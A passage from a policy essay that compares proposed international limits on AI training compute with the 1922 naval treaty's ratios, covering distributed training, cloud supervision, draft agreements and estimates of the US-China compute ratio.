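Counting by location is even less effective when a developer spreads one training run over several data centers. Normally, each chip computes adjustments to a shared model from its own portion of the data, and the chips combine these adjustments after every step, which requires very fast connections. Over slower connections, each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Combining every 50 steps instead of every step reduces the data exchanged to about a fiftieth,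 and compression can reduce it further. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the run may need more compute to reach the same quality.

Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, shows how far this had come by March 2026. Volunteers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) over ordinary internet connections, and its developers described it as the largest run of its kind. A common rule of thumb gives the compute:

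training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The result is about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the largest runs of 2025. The 758 H100s that the American rule leaves uncontrolled at a single data center could do the same work in about two weeks.

Large companies with their own fiber lines can spread much larger training runs across sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, and outsiders estimate that the run used around 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a hundred times the compute used for Covenant-72B. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked AI data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia to work on the same jobs. Companies rarely publish the size of such runs, so the true record by late 2026 is probably higher.

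Suppose a developer splits a run equally between Malaysia, Brazil and Thailand. Under a location rule, each country counts only a third of the chips, and none of them finds a run large enough to worry about. A limit on each site has the same weakness. Matching the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example of a 116-day run would take about 132 sites with 758 H100s each. That many sites would be awkward to manage, but newer chips and better methods will make it easier to use many small sites.

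The American rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That definition clearly fits one operator with several buildings, but it less clearly fits two unrelated operators whose customer connects their sites with its own software, since the operators may not know about each other. A user quota works better here because it counts all of a customer's chips together wherever they are, if the operators report to someone who can compare their records.

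### Cloud providers as supervisors

Although renting computing power looks like a way around a quota, the cloud provider keeps the chips while the customer uses them and can end the customer's access within minutes. A shipbuilder such as Armstrong had no say in where a battleship went or what it fired at after delivery. Britain could stop Sultan Osman I from joining the Ottoman fleet only because the ship was still in England.

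To bill its customers, a cloud provider has to record how many chips each one used and for how long, which is most of the information a user quota needs. The logs of GPU-hours that Dean and Larsen want AI companies to keep resemble an ordinary cloud invoice with more detail about the work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, proposed that governments rely on providers to keep records, verify what customers do and act against violations.

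In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. A shipyard could not have disabled a battleship already at sea. But Microsoft acted on a newspaper's investigation, and said that it had checked its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. Providers can count the chips and hours a customer uses fairly reliably, but they usually promise this kind of privacy, so they may not know what a job is for.

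Providers may not know who the customer is, either, and they lose money if they ask too many questions. A provider that has borrowed heavily to buy chips has a strong incentive to accept a newly registered Malaysian company at face value. The Cloud Security Act would protect providers that choose to report a suspicious customer, but a treaty could hardly rely on voluntary reports. It would have to require providers to identify the real customer and auditors to check that they had done so. A government that wanted to cheat could also order its own providers to falsify their records, so the method works best when the provider and the customer come from rival countries.

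A provider that cuts off a customer can stop future work, but it can't take back a finished model that the developer has already copied. At two bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 144 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The provider would therefore have to notice a forbidden training run while it was under way, and a 116-day run gives it a fair chance to do so. Weekly reports on large customers would probably be enough, while an annual declaration would often come too late.

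With those conditions, rental should be easier to supervise than ownership. If a Chinese developer keeps 100,000 chips in its own building in China, outsiders depend on inspections that Beijing would have to permit. If it rents them in Malaysia, a separate company holds the chips, counts the hours and can turn them off. A treaty might reasonably encourage states to hold part of their quotas this way. The November rule instead gives large Chinese customers a reason to move work out of data centers where the United States has some influence and into Chinese ones where it has very little. That may still make sense for Washington, because Chinese factories can't yet make enough chips to replace the rented ones.

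China would have its own objection to renting under a treaty. Compute that an American or Malaysian company can turn off is worth less to China than compute at home, even if both use the same amount of quota. The Ottomans had a similar problem in 1914, when they had paid for two battleships and received neither. Article XVII addressed this problem for warships, and a compute treaty would need a similar rule. Providers would have to keep serving a foreign customer within its quota, even in a political crisis, and could cut it off only for a breach that an agreed body had confirmed. That body would need to decide within days, or a developer could finish its training run before the ruling.

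## Draft AI agreements and the problem of the smaller share

Rules for counting, inspecting and renting chips all assume that the parties have already agreed on the size of each quota. Most published drafts avoid that negotiation. The most detailed one, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the 1922 treaty several times, but not for its ratio.

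### One limit for every country

The draft aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its main tool is a limit on the size of training runs:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, with code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
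| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

A second rule requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a developer with one undeclared cluster of that size could hardly complete a run that the first rule bans.

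These limits were strict even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, used about three times the permitted compute, and the largest runs of that year used about 500 times as much. The drafters wanted a wide margin because better algorithms keep increasing what developers can do with each FLOP.

The drafters cite the naval treaty as one precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have. The draft says that limits on warship displacement forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. This is slightly imprecise, because the 35,000-ton limit applied to new ships, while the scrapping followed from each country's total tonnage and its list of ships to keep. The drafters are therefore using the part of the treaty that set each country's share to support a rule that doesn't set shares.

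The other borrowings are sounder. The draft notes in a footnote that the 1922 treaty lists by name the ships to be scrapped, and its article on chips cites the navies' inventories of ships and tonnage. The draft's own inventory is far more ambitious. Within 120 days, each country must register the location, type and number of all chips in clusters above the limit, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Finding the chips in the first 120 days would be much harder than recording them, since a database can hold millions of serial numbers as easily as a treaty could hold 70 names.

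Because the training limit is the same for everyone and very low, the draft doesn't need a ratio. A million H100s at half speed could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 33 minutes. The United States and China both have more than a million H100-equivalents, so additional chips would not entitle either to train a larger model. They would still be valuable for inference, which the draft allows. A country with nine times as many chips could serve nine times as many users.

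Equal limits also require some countries to give up more than others. The drafters acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI under their agreement. They also create a different hierarchy, in which the United States and China are at first the only members of the governing council and each has a veto. Other countries would accept less say in decisions, instead of the smaller tonnage that the lesser powers accepted in 1922. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website is less strict on this point, since two-thirds of the council could approve exceptions.

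### Quotas for chip production and new data centers

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes national quotas, but for making chips. An international agreement would give each country or bloc a production quota to divide among its manufacturers. The paper's examples are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China is not among them, although nothing in the proposal rules it out. A separate system of export controls would limit how many chips each buyer could purchase.

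A production quota would not preserve a ratio between rivals. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and would need a very large quota, but American companies buy most of those chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the quotas for risk, demand, geopolitical stability and existing stockpiles, but they give no formula for the shares. Of their two main models, the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs without needing the manufacturers' consent, while the oil exporters' group OPEC needs its members to agree. That makes OPEC the closer but less encouraging comparison. Angola left OPEC at the end of 2023 after rejecting a reduced quota.

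A third idea is to limit growth. The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, on Continuations, proposes that the United States and China negotiate a limit on the gigawatts of new data centers they build. They would still have to negotiate a ratio, although this sounds simpler than dividing chips. Suppose the United States starts with 18 million H100-equivalents and China with 2 million, and each may add 10 gigawatts. At 141,000 H100-equivalents per 100 megawatts, each side gains 14.1 million. The ratio falls from 9:1 to 2:1, or somewhat less if China's chips use more electricity for the same work. To keep it at 9:1, the United States would need nine times China's allowance.

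### American and Chinese shares of compute

In April 2026, AI Frontiers put the ratio of American to Chinese compute between 9:1 and 12:1. The naval ratio of 5:3 is only about 1.67:1.

Analysts start such an estimate with the chips each country has installed. For China, they add domestic production, legal imports and smuggled chips, then subtract worn-out or retired chips. They weight each type of chip by its performance. Several of these inputs are in serious dispute. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, could produce 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Huawei's best chip has roughly three-quarters of an H100's processing power, so the difference could amount to up to 450,000 H100-equivalents.

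Smuggling has an even larger effect. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, which implies a total of 2 million and leaves 1.34 million from other sources. Assume that American owners held 16 million, or four-fifths of a world total of 20 million:

| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | China's total | American to Chinese compute |
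|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 million | 11.9:1 |
| 290,000 (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 1.63 million | 9.8:1 |
| 660,000 (median) | 2.00 million | 8.0:1 |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 2.94 million | 5.4:1 |

On these assumptions, a ratio between 9:1 and 12:1 is right only if smugglers moved fewer chips than Epoch AI's median estimate. China would know its own total better than anyone else, and it could gain from revealing a large stock in negotiations, because if the treaty froze existing shares, every chip it admitted to would raise its quota.

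The gap has probably widened since then. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold in 2026, it would reach 66 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese factories to make between 2 and 4.5 percent of the new compute, or roughly 0.9 to 2.1 million. China would then have 2.9 to 4.1 million before any imports. If American owners still held four-fifths of the world's stock, the ratio would be between 13:1 and 18:1. This is a projection from growth rates, and large imports would change it. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s. Deliveries on that scale would lower the ratio to between 9:1 and 11:1. But ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* describes China as refusing even the Nvidia exports that Washington has approved.

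To see what different ratios would require, suppose that the two countries hold 20 million H100-equivalents between them, that the true ratio is 9:1, and that a treaty caps the total where it is:

| Division | United States | China | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the true 9:1 | 18.0 million | 2.0 million | Nothing |
| Frozen at a mistaken estimate of 12:1 | 18.5 million | 1.5 million | China gives up about 460,000 |
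| 5:3 | 12.5 million | 7.5 million | The United States gives up 5.5 million |
| Parity | 10.0 million | 10.0 million | The United States gives up 8 million |

At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, a 5:3 split would cost American owners chips worth about $140 billion.

The 5:3 ratio of 1922 required no such transfer of strength. Japan kept ten capital ships totaling 301,320 tons, 60 percent of the 500,650 tons that the United States kept, so the ratio confirmed what the two navies already had. An AI agreement that follows the naval precedent therefore has to adopt either the 5:3 ratio or the method of freezing existing strength. The ratio would greatly reduce the American lead, and a freeze would give China about a ninth of the American quota.

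Some American politicians already think in ratios, though much more unequal ones than 5:3. AI Frontiers reports that Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to allow chip exports only while American data centers have at least ten times as much compute as Chinese ones. AI Frontiers favors exports but would aim for 8:1 or 9:1.

### Whether China would accept second place

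The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower AI development in September 2026. In October, Salib and co-author Simon Goldstein argued in response that China won't agree to a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore think the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In effect, Washington would hold back from throttling China in exchange for an agreement on pace.

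In this argument, a mutual deal is more attractive to accept, and the threat adds pressure by making refusal worse. By the same reasoning, freezing compute at 9:1 would be about the worst offer Washington could make, because it would require the strongest threat.

Chinese reactions to the calls for a slowdown support the first part. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who regard both sides of the American debate as ways to contain China and preserve American dominance. China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Such public statements are also a way to bargain, so China may not actually refuse everything it says it will.

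China may be more patient than these statements suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China would accept lagging somewhat in compute and models for about ten years while catching up in chipmaking and trying to lead in applying AI. This doesn't contradict Goldstein and Salib, whose claim is about permanent second place. China can tolerate a lag that it expects to close, but a frozen ratio would prevent it from closing the gap.

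China can reasonably expect to narrow the gap in chipmaking. Tech Policy Press reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has reached 7-nanometer production without the most advanced lithography machines and has reportedly made some 5-nanometer chips, though at high cost and with many defects. It also says that people who expected export restrictions to freeze the gap have repeatedly been too optimistic. Beijing would probably find it easier to sign a treaty that had a fixed end date, or that raised China's share on a schedule, than one that set a permanent ratio of any size.

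How well the threat would work depends on what Washington restricts. Chip exports are the obvious choice, because China's own factories make so few advanced chips, but China already seems willing to refuse some that it is allowed to buy. Tariffs or a wider embargo look less promising. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* argues that China is less vulnerable to tariff threats because it has become less dependent on the American market, and that it has shown it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals and magnets. *America Has Lost Its Leverage Over China* (2026), an essay reposted by the site QOSHE, recalls that President Trump imposed what amounted to a trade embargo in the spring of 2025, that Beijing matched it, and that within months Trump was promoting a "G-2" partnership. Threatening another embargo might still have some force, because both countries would suffer from it, but China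 has already met one without backing down.

Offering to sell China chips might work better than threatening it. Under a 5:3 split of 20 million H100-equivalents, China could add 5.5 million, far more than its factories are likely to make in a year. A guarantee that American companies would sell it the difference would be very valuable to China, and Washington could suspend the sales if China broke the agreement. American politicians who want a 10:1 lead would strongly oppose this.

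Japan's delegates asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage but settled for 60 percent in 1922. In exchange, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases on most of their western Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines, which would make it harder for their fleets to fight near Japan. The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, also judged that Japan could not afford a building race with the United States.

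The navy was never united behind this judgment, which did not outlast the politicians who held it. After the 1930 treaty again set Japan's heavy cruisers at about 60 percent, a nationalist shot and badly wounded Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had pushed the treaty through. By 1934 Japan was demanding parity, and it left the treaty system after failing to get it. The ratio had hardly changed, and for some types of ship it had moved in Japan's favor. A government may have good reasons to accept a smaller share, but it can't ensure that its successors will agree with them.

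### Whether a lead in AI compounds

Japan's 60 percent was at least a stable position. Superior numbers did bring increasing returns in battle. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the First World War, a fleet's strength grows with the square of the number of ships, because a larger fleet fires more shells and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 15 American battleships fought 9 equally good Japanese ones to the end:

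American survivors = √(15² − 9²) = 12

If the fleets fought, Japan would lose all nine of its ships and the United States would lose three of its fifteen. But if they never fought, the ratio would still be 15:9 a year later, because battleships do nothing to improve the next generation of battleships.

AI can help design its successors. In its draft agreement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of a feedback loop in which AIs take over AI research and produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. If more compute speeds up research, the country with more chips also improves its algorithms faster, and its lead grows even if neither country adds chips.

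A rough model shows how much this could matter. Two countries keep their stocks of chips fixed for five years. The leader's algorithms become three times as efficient every year. The pace of progress depends on research compute as follows:

pace = constant × (research compute)^0.3

With this exponent, which is invented for the example, twice the compute makes research 23 percent faster. A country with three-fifths of the leader's compute would need 14 months for each tripling instead of 12, and a country with a ninth would need 23 months. The table multiplies chips by algorithmic efficiency to give each side's effective compute after five years:

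| How algorithms spread | Starting at 5:3 | Starting at 9:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have the same algorithms | 1.7:1 | 9:1 |
| The follower copies each advance six months late | 2.9:1 | 16:1 |
| Each side has only its own discoveries | 3.6:1 | 128:1 |

The lead keeps growing only in the last row. When the follower can copy, the lead rises once, by the value of six months' progress, and then stays there. The last row may understate the lead, because the calculation assumes that the leader's pace is constant. If better AI models sped up research, the leader would pull away faster.

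The best evidence against strong compounding is how close China has stayed. The institute's drafters estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Yet a country with a ninth of the leader's compute, growing 3.3-fold a year, would need about 22 months to reach the leader's present stock. Chinese developers seem to have made up much of the difference with published methods, distillation and good engineering.

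This record may not last. Chinese developers caught up during a period when people still did most AI research and companies sold access to their best models. If a company kept its strongest model for internal research, rivals would have little to copy, and the last row of the table would become more realistic. The size of the gap also matters greatly. At 5:3, the smaller party could perhaps accept its position even in the worst row, but at 9:1 it could end up with less than a hundredth of its rival's effective compute. A government that thought this likely would be reckless to sign.

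Compounding also makes the leader less willing to compromise, since the disadvantage from giving up chips now would grow over time. An agreement could address this by restricting research as well as chips, either by limiting companies' research compute or by banning some research outright. The institute's draft prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence. The ban was proposed for other reasons, but it would also make accepting a smaller stock of chips less dangerous.

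### US-China talks in late 2026

The United States and China are nowhere near negotiating shares. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI, after none had been held since 2024, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). American officials wanted a joint working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate. After many delays, AI instead became part of trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI within those talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

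Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that month that a deal to avoid losing control of AI would be "like a one-page document". The 1922 naval treaty's lists of ships alone were longer than a page. Neither president wanted a slowdown. Ten days before their September summit, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

At the summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

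Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator and gave few details. On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

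*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders' disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Those disputes are the nearest thing to a negotiation over compute shares, and so far Washington has settled its side of them by regulation. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) argues that Beijing is concentrating on its long-term competitive position and isn't looking for a breakthrough with Trump. If so, Beijing has little reason to accept a fixed share of compute while it expects to gain a larger one.
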